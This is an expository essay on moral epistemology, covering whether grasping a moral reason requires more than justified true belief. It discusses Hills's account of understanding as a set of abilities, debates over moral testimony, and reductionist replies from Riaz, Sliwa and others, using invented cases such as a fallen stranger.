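# Grasping a moral reason: whether it takes more than justified true belief, and how it differs from detecting the facts that make it a reason

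## Reasons, the facts that provide them, and what one can believe about them

A person has moral understanding when they see why an act is right or wrong, or how some consideration bears on what to do. The topic belongs partly to ethics and partly to epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Someone can hold a true moral belief on good evidence, and even repeat the correct explanation of it, yet still seem to have missed the point. Some philosophers say such a person lacks a "grasp" of the reasons, which no amount of well-supported true belief guarantees. Others think the person simply needs to know more. Philosophers also ask how grasping a moral reason differs from noticing the ordinary facts it starts from. Noticing that someone is in pain seems different from taking the pain as a reason to help, but it is hard to say what the difference is.

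### Reasons that favour and reasons that move

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act or attitude, or against it. The phrase "counts in favour of" comes from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, and most of the field has adopted it. A motivating reason is a consideration in light of which someone acts. The two often coincide. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a finance minister has a normative reason to tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity. That same consideration may be what moves her. A corrupt minister might introduce the identical tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The good reason for the tax would still exist, but she would not be acting on it.

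The reasons that favour an act can be very different from those that move someone to do it. Nothing favours Othello's killing Desdemona in Shakespeare's play. He is moved by her supposed infidelity, which never happened, and the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. Many philosophers therefore add a third category, the explanatory reason, for whatever accounts for an act without favouring it or figuring in the agent's thinking. *Stage Setting* (Logins 2022) gives a more everyday example: heavy traffic explains why someone is late, but nobody decides to be late on the basis of the traffic.

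A normative reason need not settle what to do. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it; if it will embarrass someone, that is a reason not to, and the stronger reason can outweigh the other. Philosophers call such reasons pro tanto, meaning "to that extent". Normative reasons also depend on how things are, and the usual view is that they are facts. If it is going to rain on Sunday, the prospect of sunshine is no reason to go to the coast, however confidently someone expects it.

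Wedgwood, however, argues in *The Pitfalls of ‘Reasons’* that "normative reason" expresses many concepts, none more central than the rest. He imagines watching from a tower as a man makes his way through a maze. In one sense the man ought to turn left, because that is the way through, but in another sense he ought to turn right, because all his evidence points right. Wedgwood may well be right, but the puzzle about grasping mostly concerns the objective sense, in which a reason exists whether or not anyone has noticed it, because a person can miss an existing reason only in that sense.

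### The reason relation

A fact is a reason *for* someone *to do* something. According to Russell's review of *Being Realistic About Reasons*, Scanlon's book of 2014, being a reason is a relation with four places:

R(p, x, c, a): the fact p is a reason for person x, in circumstances c, to do act a.

The place marked *a* can also hold an attitude, such as a belief or a feeling. The blog post *scanlon on ontology of reason relations* (2017) shows with an example why the person and the circumstances need their own places. If you are a fireman whose job is to save what you can of burning buildings, the fact that a building is on fire is a reason for you to go in, while for most other people it is a reason to stay out. Väyrynen, in *A Wrong Turn to Reasons?*, uses a shorter formula that counts facts about the person among the circumstances, and mentions that one could also add the time and the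 strength of the reason, but the choice of formula makes little difference.

An ordinary, non-normative fact usually fills the first place in the reason relation. Raz (2008), in *Reason, Reasons and Normativity*, gives the example that the fact that I am hungry is a reason to eat. Such a fact is a reason-giving feature of the situation. Scanlon allows that a normative fact, such as a law's being unjust, can also be a reason. The fact that p stands in the reason relation to some act is distinct from the fact that p holds. Väyrynen calls it "a further normative fact about P". A doctor could describe an injury in full detail without mentioning that it gives anyone a reason to do anything.

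Most accounts of what the relation is preserve this gap between p and R(p, x, c, a). Scanlon thinks no one can explain "counts in favour of" in more basic terms. Others have tried, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry groups their attempts. One group ties reasons to explanations of what a person ought to do, another to good deliberation, and another to ends, either things the person desires or things of value. On a simple desire-based view, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go because going would get him something he wants. Even on this view, "there will be dancing" and "the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go" are different claims, and someone could believe the first without ever having considered the second.

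We can also ask why p is a reason. Väyrynen argues that claims about reasons typically call for an explanation, even obvious ones, such as the claim that the death of a person's child is a reason for her to feel sad. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, is less sure that an explanation always exists. Suppose Konstantin wants to marry Kitty because his life will be happy and meaningful if he does. Perhaps nothing further explains why that is a reason to marry her. If so, no one can understand why it is a reason, and it would be unfair to fault Konstantin for lacking an explanation.

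### Knowledge, justified true belief and understanding why

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers defined knowledge roughly as justified true belief: a person knows that P if and only if P is true, the person believes that P, and the person is justified in believing it. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that meeting these conditions is not enough. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job and, without knowing it, he also has ten coins in his pocket. Smith's belief is true and justified, but it is not knowledge, because the coins that make it true are ones he never counted.

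The case relies on the assumptions that good evidence can support a false belief and that a person who validly deduces something from a justified belief also has justification for the conclusion. Both are hard to give up, so knowledge takes at least justified true belief plus something that excludes this sort of luck. Philosophers still don't agree on what that something is.

This matters for how one reads the claim that grasping a moral reason takes "more than justified true belief". Taken literally the claim is cheap, because almost everyone since Gettier accepts that plain knowledge takes more than justified true belief. A philosopher who thinks moral understanding is only a kind of knowledge can agree with it. The interesting version says that understanding needs an element that remains missing even after one has repaired Gettier's problem and granted the person knowledge. (Whether luck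 can spoil understanding in the way it spoils knowledge is a separate dispute.)

Understanding why something is so seems different from knowing that it is so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook, and who may know a great deal while understanding very little. It is much harder to imagine someone who understands a great deal but knows very little. Understanding why also requires the right explanation. If faulty wiring burned down your house and you blame an arsonist, you know that the house burned down but do not understand why. Most writers accept this, but they disagree about whether believing a correct explanation on good grounds, and not by luck, is enough for understanding why.

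### What one can believe about a stranger's pain

An invented case helps distinguish these matters. A stranger has fallen in the street and is in pain, and three people are close enough to help. Dora carries a reliable device that lights up whenever someone nearby is in pain, and she knows from the manual what the light means. She glances at the light but attaches no significance to it. Tom believes that another person's pain is a reason to help, because a thoroughly reliable adviser told him so, but he can do little with this belief. Sara looks at the stranger and sees the pain as calling for help.

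There are three different things that someone in this street might justifiably and truly believe:

- *that p*: the stranger is in pain;
- *that p is a reason to do a*: the stranger's pain is a reason to help;
- *that p is a reason to do a because r*: the stranger's pain is a reason to help because, say, pain is bad for whoever suffers it and help would relieve it.

(The r here is only a placeholder. Moral theories would fill it in differently.)

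Dora believes that p, but grasping a moral reason plainly takes more than that. We don't need a theory of understanding to establish this, because a belief about pain is not yet a belief about reasons. More information of the same sort would not help her either. Dishaw describes a selfish nutritionist who can explain in great detail how undercooked chicken made his partner ill, but who does not treat her illness as a reason to look after her. Learning more about food poisoning would bring him no closer to doing so. Without her manual, Dora would not even believe that the stranger is in pain, although the device would still reliably detect the pain, which is the feature that provides the reason. Detection can even lead to the right response without any thought of reasons. Raz points out that hungry animals eat, as they have reason to, whether or not they have rational powers. An argument that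 uses someone in Dora's position to show that moral understanding goes beyond justified true belief therefore shows something nobody denies.

Tom's case is harder. He believes that the stranger's pain is a reason to help, and he can even derive this. Scanlon separates "pure" normative claims, such as the claim that for anyone in certain circumstances another's pain is a reason to help, from the "mixed" claims that follow from them together with particular facts. Tom has the general claim from his adviser and can see the stranger on the pavement, so he concludes that he has a reason to help here and now. No premise is missing and the inference is sound. But he has no idea whether the pain counts for less if the stranger fell while showing off, whether it outweighs his need to catch a train, or whether an injured dog would give him a reason of the same kind.

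One diagnosis is that Tom lacks the explanation. He knows that pain is a reason but not why, so he needs a further piece of knowledge. The philosopher Robert Hopkins, whom *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* quotes, holds a compatible view, that other people's word can supply moral knowledge but we are morally required to grasp for ourselves the reasons why moral truths hold. But Sara may not have an explanation either. If someone asked her why pain is a reason to help, she might only look puzzled, and few would conclude that she had missed the point. Dishaw similarly observes that a person who has promised to help a friend move can understand how the promise bears on the morning's plans without any theory of why promises bind. A defender of the first diagnosis can reply that Sara does know why but cannot put it into words. If she does not, the difference between Tom and Sara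 must lie somewhere other than in r, perhaps in the way she takes the pain as a reason, which some philosophers regard as a belief and others as something closer to perception.

Suppose the adviser also tells Tom why pain is a reason to help. Tom believes this too, truly and with good grounds, but still hesitates over the dog and the train. Alison Hills, the best-known defender of the view that grasping is something separate, would say that he lacks a set of abilities to use the explanation, such as drawing the right conclusion in a new case. Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, denies that grasping is a distinct psychological state and holds that grasping why something is so is a way of knowing why. Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, also rejects the separation. She identifies moral understanding with the ability to know right from wrong,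 and objects that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow to account for what people learn from living through something. On views that tie understanding to knowledge, Tom presumably hesitates because he doesn't know further things that the adviser's one sentence didn't cover, about dogs or about how much pain matters relative to a train.

The case of the fallen stranger raises two questions. The first is whether someone with a justified true belief that a fact is a reason to act, and perhaps also about why it is one, needs only more knowledge to understand the reason, or something further. The second is how detecting a feature that gives a reason, as Dora's device does, differs from taking that feature as a reason, as Sara does.

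## Grasping as the ability to use an explanation

Mary has thought hard about vegetarianism. She tells her friend Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern animal farming is cruel, and Eleanor, who has good reason to trust Mary, believes her. If Mary is right, both of them now know that eating meat is wrong and why. Suppose someone then asks them about eggs from caged hens, or venison from a wild deer. Mary can work out what her objection to farming implies for each, but Eleanor may not be able to, because she knows only what Mary told her.

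Alison Hills uses the case of Mary and Eleanor in *Understanding Why* (2016) to argue that someone can know why an act is wrong without understanding why. She had already defended the idea in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and *The Beloved Self* (2010). In the 2009 version of the case, which Sliwa quotes in *In defense of moral testimony* (2012), the friend tells Eleanor only that eating meat is wrong. A critic can easily explain Eleanor's lack of understanding in that version by pointing out that nobody has told her the reason. The 2016 version is harder to explain away because Mary tells her the reason.

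Writing p for a moral claim and q for whatever explains it, we can set out the argument like this:

1. By trusting someone reliable, a person can come to have a justified true belief that p because q, and even to know it.
2. That person may still be unable to use the explanation, for instance to work out what to think about a similar case.
3. Understanding why p requires being able to use the explanation.
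4. So understanding why p requires more than a justified true belief, or even knowledge, that p because q.

For this argument, Hills only has to show that one person like Eleanor could have the knowledge and lack the ability, even if testimony sometimes produces understanding.

The first premise is fairly safe. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers several reasons to doubt that people can learn moral truths by being told them, and finds these reasons weak. For example, moral experts may be hard to identify, but an adviser only needs to be right about the question at hand. The second premise is more open to attack. According to Morita (2024), Emily Sullivan argues that knowing a proposition already takes the abilities that Hills associates with understanding. This is partly right, since a person who could do nothing at all with the sentence "animal farming is cruel" would hardly count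 as believing it. But believing it seems to take much less than applying it to venison. Whether to accept the third premise depends on which abilities Hills has in mind.

### The ball and the six abilities

Hills explains the metaphor of "grasping" through its literal sense. Someone holding a ball can turn it round, throw it or pass it to her other hand if she chooses, while someone who merely knows that the ball is on the shelf can't. Similarly, someone who grasps an explanation has the connection between p and q under her control, which Hills calls "cognitive control".

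She divides this control into six abilities. A person who understands why p judges that p, judges that q is why p, and can exercise all six abilities successfully in the right sort of circumstances. In the example of the stranger who has fallen in the street, Tom knows only from his adviser that another person's pain is a reason to help. Let p be "Tom ought to help the stranger" and q be "the stranger is in pain and Tom could relieve it".

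Two of the abilities concern a second pair of propositions, p′ and q′, which are similar to p and q but not identical. For example, Tom might also meet a small boy who is unhurt but has lost his mother in the crowd. Then p′ would be "Tom ought to stay with the boy" and q′ would be "the boy is frightened and company would calm him".

1. *Following someone else's explanation of why p.* A passer-by says that the stranger's ankle hurts and that an arm to lean on would ease it. Tom can see how this bears on whether he should stop.
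2. *Explaining why p in one's own words.* Tom can do more than repeat the adviser's sentence. He might say, "She's hurting, and I could do something about it."
3. *Concluding that p, or probably p, from q.* Nobody tells Tom what he ought to do. He learns that the stranger is in pain and concludes that he should help.
4. *Concluding that p′, or probably p′, from q′.* Tom learns that the boy is frightened and concludes that he should stay, although his adviser never mentioned fear.
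5. *Giving the right explanation, q, when told that p.* Told only that he ought to help the stranger, Tom picks out the pain, and not the fact that people are watching.
6. *Giving the right explanation, q′, when told that p′.* Told that he ought to stay with the boy, Tom says that the boy is frightened. He doesn't say that the boy is in pain, which would be false.

Tom could manage much of this list from memory. The adviser's sentence links pain with helping, so he can infer helping from pain, which is the third ability, and explain helping by pain, which is the fifth. A little skill at paraphrase would give him the second. Memory would help him much less with the boy. Hills relies on the changed cases to separate understanding from knowing why, because a person can know why p and yet be unable to explain p′ or to infer it from q′.

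The test therefore depends heavily on which cases count as similar. Tom passes too easily if changing a sore ankle to a sore elbow makes the case different enough. But if the new case can be as remote as a dispute over inheritance, hardly anyone would count as understanding why they should help people who fall over. The frightened boy seems like a fair test because fear and pain are both ways of suffering, but it takes some moral knowledge to see that suffering is the similarity that matters. Hills gives no rule for deciding which cases are similar enough, though she may not need one, since people ordinarily speak of understanding something more or less well, and abilities also come in degrees.

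Because the abilities are central, Hills compares moral understanding to know-how, which people usually acquire by practice. One doesn't learn to swim by listening to a description of swimming. Some philosophers object that know-how is itself knowledge of propositions, in which case the comparison would not take understanding outside knowledge. Hills replies that even these philosophers admit that know-how is difficult to pass on by telling, so understanding would still differ from ordinary knowledge in the way that matters for trusting testimony. That is a reasonable reply about testimony, but it gives up some ground. It leaves open that understanding is a special kind of knowledge, one that happens to be hard to put into words. (*The Beloved Self* also contains a separate argument, about textbooks on Stalin that are accurate only by luck.)

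### Why understanding matters morally

Hills values understanding partly because of what people owe each other. In a passage of the 2009 paper quoted in *Idealization in Moral Understanding* (Waggoner 2025), Hills describes the exchange of reasons as a core ethical practice and says that being in a position to justify oneself to others is morally important. If Tom misses his train to help the stranger, and so misses his daughter's concert, she may want to know why. "My adviser says that pain is a reason to help" is a poor answer, even if the adviser is right, because it gives her nothing to weigh against the concert. Tom also couldn't go on to discuss whether a less serious fall would have been worth missing the concert for.

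Understanding also helps people to act rightly. Hills allows that someone's moral instincts could be infallible, but she thinks this is unlikely because moral reasons are hard to assess and interact in complicated ways. Someone who can use the reasons will cope with more kinds of situations than someone who only has a set of answers.

Moral worth is the credit an agent earns for doing the right thing for the right reasons. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and only the first one's act has moral worth. Hills adds someone who gives correct change because another person told him it was right. His motives may be good, but the other person's saying so isn't what makes the act right, and Hills concludes that his act is right but has no moral worth.

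Her conclusion is less convincing for people who have also learned the reason. Jones and Schroeter (2014) hold that testimony can transfer knowledge of moral reasons, and that people who learn those reasons this way can act for them. Hills accepts the first claim but rejects the second, because she thinks testimony doesn't transfer understanding. Yet if Tom stops because the stranger is in pain, the pain seems to be the reason he acts on, however he came to know that it mattered. He may well do badly with the next person he meets, but that seems to be a fault in his preparation for other cases, not in this act.

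Julia Markovits argues that acting on testimony alone can have moral worth. If a doctor tells a patient to take a medicine, her advice gives him good reason to take it, so he can do the right thing for the right reason without any medical knowledge. Hills answers that the doctor responds to facts about the medicine, while the patient responds only to what the doctor says, and that a theory of moral worth should reflect the same difference in moral cases. It probably should, but it could give more credit to the person who understands and still give some to the person who relies on testimony.

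Hills also connects understanding with good character. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* traces her view to Aristotle, who compared the virtuous person to a carpenter's rule. Hills calls such a person "her own moral compass", whereas someone who depends on advice merely has access to one. Robert Howell agrees that something is wrong with the character of people who defer, but he attributes it to poor integration. A person who has learned from testimony that she should give to the needy may feel no inclination to do so, and the belief may have little connection with her other beliefs. Hills points out that moral intuition has the same weakness, since someone can "just see" that stem cell research is acceptable without connecting this to her other moral views.

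### Deferring to other people

Hills nonetheless concludes that deferring is typically less than ideal but not always wrong. The 2009 paper argues that adults who can think about moral questions for themselves have strong reasons to do so, and that refusing to is unacceptable. *Moral Testimony* is more permissive towards people whose moral understanding falls short. Hills compares them with people who drink too much. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but it doesn't follow that everyone should try to, because some would fail to stop there. Likewise, some people should practise making their own moral judgements, while others would do better to find someone reliable and do as that person says.

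Sliwa thinks that even this is too suspicious of testimony. In one of her examples, Susan's friends are playing pranks on a new girl at school, and Susan can't tell whether it has turned into bullying. She knows that she is likely to make excuses for her friends, so she asks someone whose judgement she trusts. Nothing seems wrong with that. A doctor who is worried that friendship with a patient is affecting how she reads an X-ray would do the same. When deferring does seem disturbing, Sliwa blames the person's ignorance rather than the deferring, as when a man has to telephone a friend to find out whether to save a drowning child at the cost of his new suit.

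Sliwa makes a good case that taking moral advice is often sensible. But Susan may still not understand why the pranks are bullying once she has her answer, so Hills could agree that Susan is sensible to take advice and still keep her argument. Sliwa also suggests that taking advice can improve people's ability to make moral distinctions, much as trainee doctors learn to read X-rays by consulting their supervisors. This fits Hills's view that moral understanding comes with practice.

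Kenneth Boyd replies more directly in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, arguing that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when the hearer already has some of the relevant reasons. In his example, Sascha believes that it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures because their lives are worth more than the pleasure of eating them. When he orders cuttlefish at a restaurant, his sister Audrey tells him that he shouldn't, because cuttlefish are very intelligent. Sascha adds this fact to the reasons he already has, and now understands why he shouldn't eat cuttlefish. Boyd calls such testimony "cooperative" because the speaker's and hearer's beliefs both help to justify what the hearer comes to believe.

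One might object that Audrey only prompted Sascha to work it out for himself. Boyd answers that the new understanding still depends on trusting the speaker. His example is a girl whose mother tells her that hitting her brother is as wrong as hitting her sister. If the girl stopped trusting her mother, she would lose the belief, and the understanding with it.

Other philosophers accept that grasping an explanation requires the abilities Hills describes, but point out that some explanations are easy to grasp. Suppose a colleague says, "Don't joke about weddings in front of Ben. His divorce came through yesterday." Almost any adult who hears this could immediately put it in other words, and would know to avoid jokes about anniversaries too. The colleague seems to have passed on an understanding of why the jokes would be unkind.

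These replies refute the claim that testimony can never convey moral understanding, but Hills claimed in 2013 only that it usually doesn't. They also don't refute her second premise, because Sascha and the colleague's listener both bring a good deal of moral competence to the conversation, and Eleanor may not. But they do rule out arguing that understanding differs from knowledge simply because testimony transmits knowledge and not understanding.

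### Whether the abilities are the grasp or a sign of it

Hills explains grasping as a set of abilities, which suggests that grasping is just having those abilities. Alternatively, grasping might be a state of mind that gives people the abilities, as remembering a map enables someone to give directions. Boyd's account is closer to this second view, because he takes grasping to be a mental representation of a proposition, the reasons for it and how they support it. He lists the abilities as a further condition on understanding.

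The comparison with holding a ball doesn't settle whether grasping an explanation is the ability to use it or what gives someone that ability. A person can throw a ball because her fingers are around it, and the position of her fingers is different from her ability to throw. But if her fingers were around the ball and could never move it, she would not have the kind of control that Hills means. Imagining that Mary loses her voice, and with it her power to explain anything, doesn't settle the question either. Hills requires success only in the right sort of circumstances, so she can say that Mary still has the ability and something is blocking it.

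A better test is someone who has the abilities for an odd reason. Suppose Tom memorises his adviser's answers to ten thousand questions, about dogs, trains, frightened boys and much else, along with several paraphrases of each. He now does well on all six abilities over a wide range of cases. If grasping consists only of having these abilities, Tom has come to grasp why he should help people. If they are only signs of grasping, he may have them without grasping why. Hills could reply that Tom is recalling conclusions instead of drawing them, and that his list will run out. But if recalling doesn't count, then it matters how he reaches his answers, as well as whether he can reach them. This brings her closer to the view that grasping lies partly in whatever produces the performance.

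The same problem comes up in the philosophy of science. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, treats "grasp" as a placeholder for whatever relation between a mind and the explanatory facts produces understanding. He proposes, roughly, that someone grasps a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. His proposal concerns scientific explanation and doesn't carry over easily to Tom, who recognises pain perfectly well but is bad at recognising when something gives him a reason to help.

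Whether these abilities are what grasping consists in or only signs of it makes little difference to the testimony argument. If Eleanor lacks them, she either lacks grasping or shows every sign of lacking it. The question matters more for Sara, who sees the stranger's pain as calling for help but can't say why. If grasping consists in the abilities, Sara lacks part of it, because she can't give an explanation in her own words. If they are only signs, she may grasp the reason completely and be bad at putting it into words.

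### How much of the explanation one must grasp

An explanation can have many steps. Tom should help because the stranger is in pain, and pain gives him a reason because it is bad for the person who has it. Perhaps there is a further account of why it is bad. Riaz suggests that the context decides how much of the explanation someone has to know. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, Mr Knightley tells Emma that it was wrong to mock Miss Bates, who is poor and was once better off. In ordinary life, he understands why the mockery was wrong if he knows those facts and knows that they made it wrong. In a discussion of moral philosophy, he would also have to know why they made it wrong.

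Explanations can also be broad, because many reasons may bear on one act. Waggoner describes a couple, Sue and Joe, deciding whether to invite Sue's ageing mother to live with them. The main reason for inviting her is her welfare, and the main reason against is the strain on their marriage. Minor reasons against include some stress for the children and the awkwardness of having a meat-eater in a house where the children are trying to be vegan. All things considered, they should invite her. Joe grasps only the two main reasons, while Sue grasps all the reasons and weighs them correctly.

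Waggoner argues that Sue has the deeper understanding, partly by drawing on Hills's point about justification. When a friend asks whether the couple have thought about their children, Joe can only repeat that the grandmother should be with her family, while Sue can explain why the children matter and why they don't matter enough to change the decision.

But Joe may find it easier to do the right thing. Even Hills, who regards moral understanding as a cognitive state, thinks it develops together with moral emotions, so Sue will probably feel the pull of every reason against the invitation. Waggoner borrows Karen Stohr's example of an employer who knows she must dismiss some staff to save her company. Because she appreciates what losing their jobs will do to them, she drives to work with dread and finds it harder to go through with the dismissals. Waggoner also cites psychological studies in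 which people who regretted a choice tended to choose differently the next time, which would be bad if their first choice had been right.

Waggoner takes her remedy from science. Biologists who model natural selection often assume an infinite population, which lets them ignore random drift even where it played some part in the outcome. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate simplification idealization. Waggoner proposes that people who want to act well should sometimes do the same and leave out minor reasons.

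One obvious difference, which Waggoner discusses, is that the biologist may know all about drift and merely set it aside. She answers that people are bad at weighing many considerations together, and cites research in which people given more information became more ambivalent or couldn't decide at all. She adds that a reason with emotional force is hard to ignore once noticed. The research supports her less than it seems to, because she defines deep understanding as weighing the reasons correctly as well as noticing them, and someone paralysed by a long list of pros and cons isn't weighing them correctly. She accepts in a footnote that a person who could weigh them all would probably act better for it. That leaves her point about feelings, which is plausible for Stohr's employer but gives most people little reason to avoid learning what is at stake.

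Joe's simpler picture also has a weakness. Suppose one of the children had an anxiety disorder that a new person in the house would make much worse. The invitation might then be a mistake, and Sue would be ready to see that, because she already counts stress on the children as a reason. Joe, who never registered it, could easily still conclude that they should invite his mother-in-law. He can explain the actual decision well enough, but he would fail at the fourth ability on Hills's list as soon as one of the reasons he left out became important.

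## Whether grasping is only more knowledge

Joe understands the decision about his mother-in-law less well than Sue does, and the obvious explanation is that he knows less about it. Reductionists, who hold that moral understanding is a kind of knowledge, say the same about Eleanor, Tom and anyone else who seems not to grasp a moral reason. The philosopher Stephen Grimm, who has some sympathy for this view, raised a problem for it in 2006 with a story about his car.

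All the gauges in Grimm's Volkswagen once seemed to be dead, and a mechanic told him the ignition switch was faulty. Grimm had excellent reason to believe this, but he couldn't see how a bad switch would affect the gauges. Knowing something involves believing it, and believing a claim is much like saying yes to it. Saying yes to "the gauges are dead because the switch is faulty" doesn't seem to be enough for understanding why they are dead.

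Grimm's other example is a student whose teacher tells her which fact is the key to a proof. She believes the teacher but can't see how the theorem depends on that fact. The teacher could spell out each dependency, and she could agree at every step without the proof becoming any clearer to her. In a passage that *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* quotes, Grimm concludes that agreeing in this way, however many times, would not amount to grasping the proof.

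### The ladder of explanations

Riaz answers that the mechanic simply knows more than Grimm. Both know that the gauges are dead because of the switch, but the mechanic also knows why a faulty switch has that effect. She generalises this into degrees of knowing why P, where each degree corresponds to knowing a longer explanation:

- *degree 1*: P because Q;
- *degree 2*: P because Q, and R is why Q explains P;
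- *degree 3*: both of these, and S is why R accounts for the link between Q and P.

In the Volkswagen case, R might be that the current for the gauges runs through the switch, and S might be that a gauge needs current to work. Grimm is at degree 1 and the mechanic is at degree 3 or higher. Tom's adviser put him at degree 1 by telling him that he ought to help because the stranger is in pain. The adviser could put him at degree 2 by adding that pain is bad for whoever has it.

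One objection is that understanding comes in degrees and knowledge does not. The philosopher Jason Stanley has argued that knowing that something is so is all or nothing, and it sounds strange to ask, "Do you know very well that Bush is the president?" Riaz replies that knowing *why* is different, since "John knows better than Mary why Bush is the president" sounds natural. On her view, John knows a fuller answer than Mary does, but each of them either knows a given answer or doesn't.

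A full answer also has to cover nearby cases. Someone who fully understood why Tom should help the stranger would also know why he should stay with the frightened boy and why he may ignore an actor groaning on a stage. Riaz argues that anyone who knew this much would have Hills's six abilities, and that Hills can't just stipulate that someone could have the knowledge and still not understand. She also thinks the six abilities are too much to ask of a beginner. A student may see why Anselm's argument for the existence of God fails before she sees why Descartes's similar argument does. The student would fail several of Hills's tests, but she has begun to understand why arguments of this type go wrong.

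The ladder handles the Volkswagen case well, but it helps less with the student and the proof, because she can accept as many rungs as her teacher supplies. Riaz agrees that accepting mathematical claims on someone's word, without knowing much mathematics, isn't grasping. She says only that people who know a lot will also accept a lot, and wholeheartedly. But the student accepts plenty of mathematical truths on good authority. If she still doesn't know much mathematics, then knowing mathematics takes more than accepting truths on good authority, and Riaz needs to explain what more it takes.

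### Experts who cannot explain

Riaz also describes people who understand a great deal but would do badly on Hills's tests. One of them, Tara, has read widely, watched people closely and often advised her friends, and her moral judgement is very good. She also belongs to a deeply religious society whose approval she values more than she realises. When she explains a judgement, she ties the real reasons to an oracle or the will of a deity in such a convoluted way that nobody could call her explanation the right one. Another character has little formal education but has spent years listening to people's troubles, advising them and seeing how the advice turned out. Asked why an act was wrong, she may say only that something about it is fishy, or that it is just like what somebody else did.

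Riaz calls such people "silent experts", and other fields have them too. When the J. Paul Getty Museum was about to buy an ancient Greek statue, it consulted Evelyn Harrison, one of the world's leading experts on Greek sculpture. She said she was sorry to hear about the purchase. She sensed something was wrong but couldn't say what.

Hills could reply that Harrison knew something was wrong before she understood what it was, and that the inarticulate adviser likewise knows *that* acts are wrong without knowing why. Riaz finds this hard to reconcile with the adviser's years of good advice on varied problems, which looks more like seeing what matters than reaching isolated correct verdicts.

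That is fairly convincing, but it raises a problem for the ladder. Even at degree 1, the adviser has to know that the act is wrong because Q, so there must be some Q that she believes but can't state. People do have beliefs they can't put into words. But the best evidence that she has this one is that her verdicts change when Q changes, which is very close to one of the abilities on Hills's list. Hills has also described an "implicit understanding". As Schechter explains in *Difficult Cases and the Epistemic Justification of Moral Belief*, it requires only the ability to draw the right conclusions in the case at hand and in similar ones. The adviser could have that without being able to explain anything, and so could Sara, who can't say why the stranger's pain calls for help.

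### How much knowledge is enough

Like Riaz, Sliwa thinks that every instance of moral understanding consists of knowledge. But she distinguishes these instances from the capacity that produces them, which is the ability to know right from wrong. Seeing that an apple is red differs from having colour vision in the same way. Someone can have the ability to know right from wrong and still fail to understand why the death penalty is wrong, if all their evidence about its deterrent effect is misleading.

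On Sliwa's account of instances of understanding, a person understands why p if and only if they have a sufficient amount of knowledge why p. She measures the amount by which possibilities the person can tell apart and rule out. Counting facts wouldn't work, because someone who learns that it was a dark and stormy night may have learned one fact or three, and has also learned that it wasn't a sunny day. Mary knows that farm animals may suffer from crowded stalls, the wrong diet, separation from their young or terror at slaughter, and she knows which of these happen. When Eleanor learns that farming is cruel, she learns that the animals are in pain or frightened or hungry, but not which.

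How much knowledge is enough for understanding depends on the context. A drawer with a little dust in it counts as empty compared with one full of junk, but not compared with a vacuum chamber. Similarly, it sounds right to say that Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why, because we are comparing her with Mary. Someone may count as understanding why smoking causes lung cancer at a dinner party of philosophers but not at a conference of lung specialists.

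This gives Sliwa an answer to Grimm's student. You can easily agree with what an expert says without coming to know what the expert knows. In her example, two people learn different things when a doctor tells them that their friend died of "small cell carcinoma". One of them is also a doctor and can now rule out large cell cancer. The other has never heard of small cell carcinoma, but can rule out a heart attack or a car crash. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Before "stalking" was a common term, a victim might know quite well how someone was wronging her but be unable to convey it fully to anyone else.

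Sliwa's account fits Tom's hesitation over the dog and the train, because his adviser's one sentence rules out so few possibilities. If Tom only needs to be told more, testimony could in principle be enough for him to grasp the reason, and Sliwa thinks it sometimes is enough. Her example is Samir, who dislikes his best friend's new boyfriend and wonders whether to say so. He sees why honesty matters and why it might hurt, but can't weigh these considerations against each other. When someone he trusts tells him that his friend's well-being is the weightier consideration, he seems to understand why he should speak up, although he didn't work it out himself. But Samir already appreciates the reasons, so his case shows only that such a person can learn their weights from someone else, not that Tom could learn everything by being told.

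Palmira, in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, argues that Sliwa's account leads to an infinite regress. Which possibilities a person must rule out depends on the context. To rule out the right ones, Palmira says, the person needs enough knowledge about the context, but how much is enough depends on a further context, and so on. The weak step is the demand for knowledge about the context. A woman can be tall by the standards of her basketball team without knowing how tall her teammates are, and a doctor can have ruled out the illness a family feared without knowing about their fear. Palmira thinks dropping this demand would leave too much to luck. But the luck affects only whether other people will call someone's knowledge "understanding", and the knowledge itself may be fully secure.

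### Know-how or ordinary knowledge

Several philosophers object to Hills's comparison between understanding and know-how. They say that the abilities she associates with understanding are not unique to it, because people also need them to know ordinary facts.

Mark Newman, a philosopher of science, describes two people who both know that planes fly because of the difference in air pressure above and below the wing. One learned this by rote and looks blank when somebody mentions hang-gliders. The other sees at once how hang-gliders stay up. Newman concludes that the second person has know-how as well as knowledge of facts, because inferring is something one does. Khalifa, in *EMU Defended*, argues instead that the second person knows an extra fact, that air pressure also keeps hang-gliders up, and probably knows in more detail how the pressure produces flight. On his view, she uses only the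 abilities that anyone needs to know a correct explanation.

The extra fact about hang-gliders doesn't explain the difference well, since she may never have thought about hang-gliders until Newman asked. She did already have the ability to work it out. Khalifa's suggestion about detail is better. If she knew that the shape of the wing produces the pressure difference, she would have a reason to expect the same of other wings.

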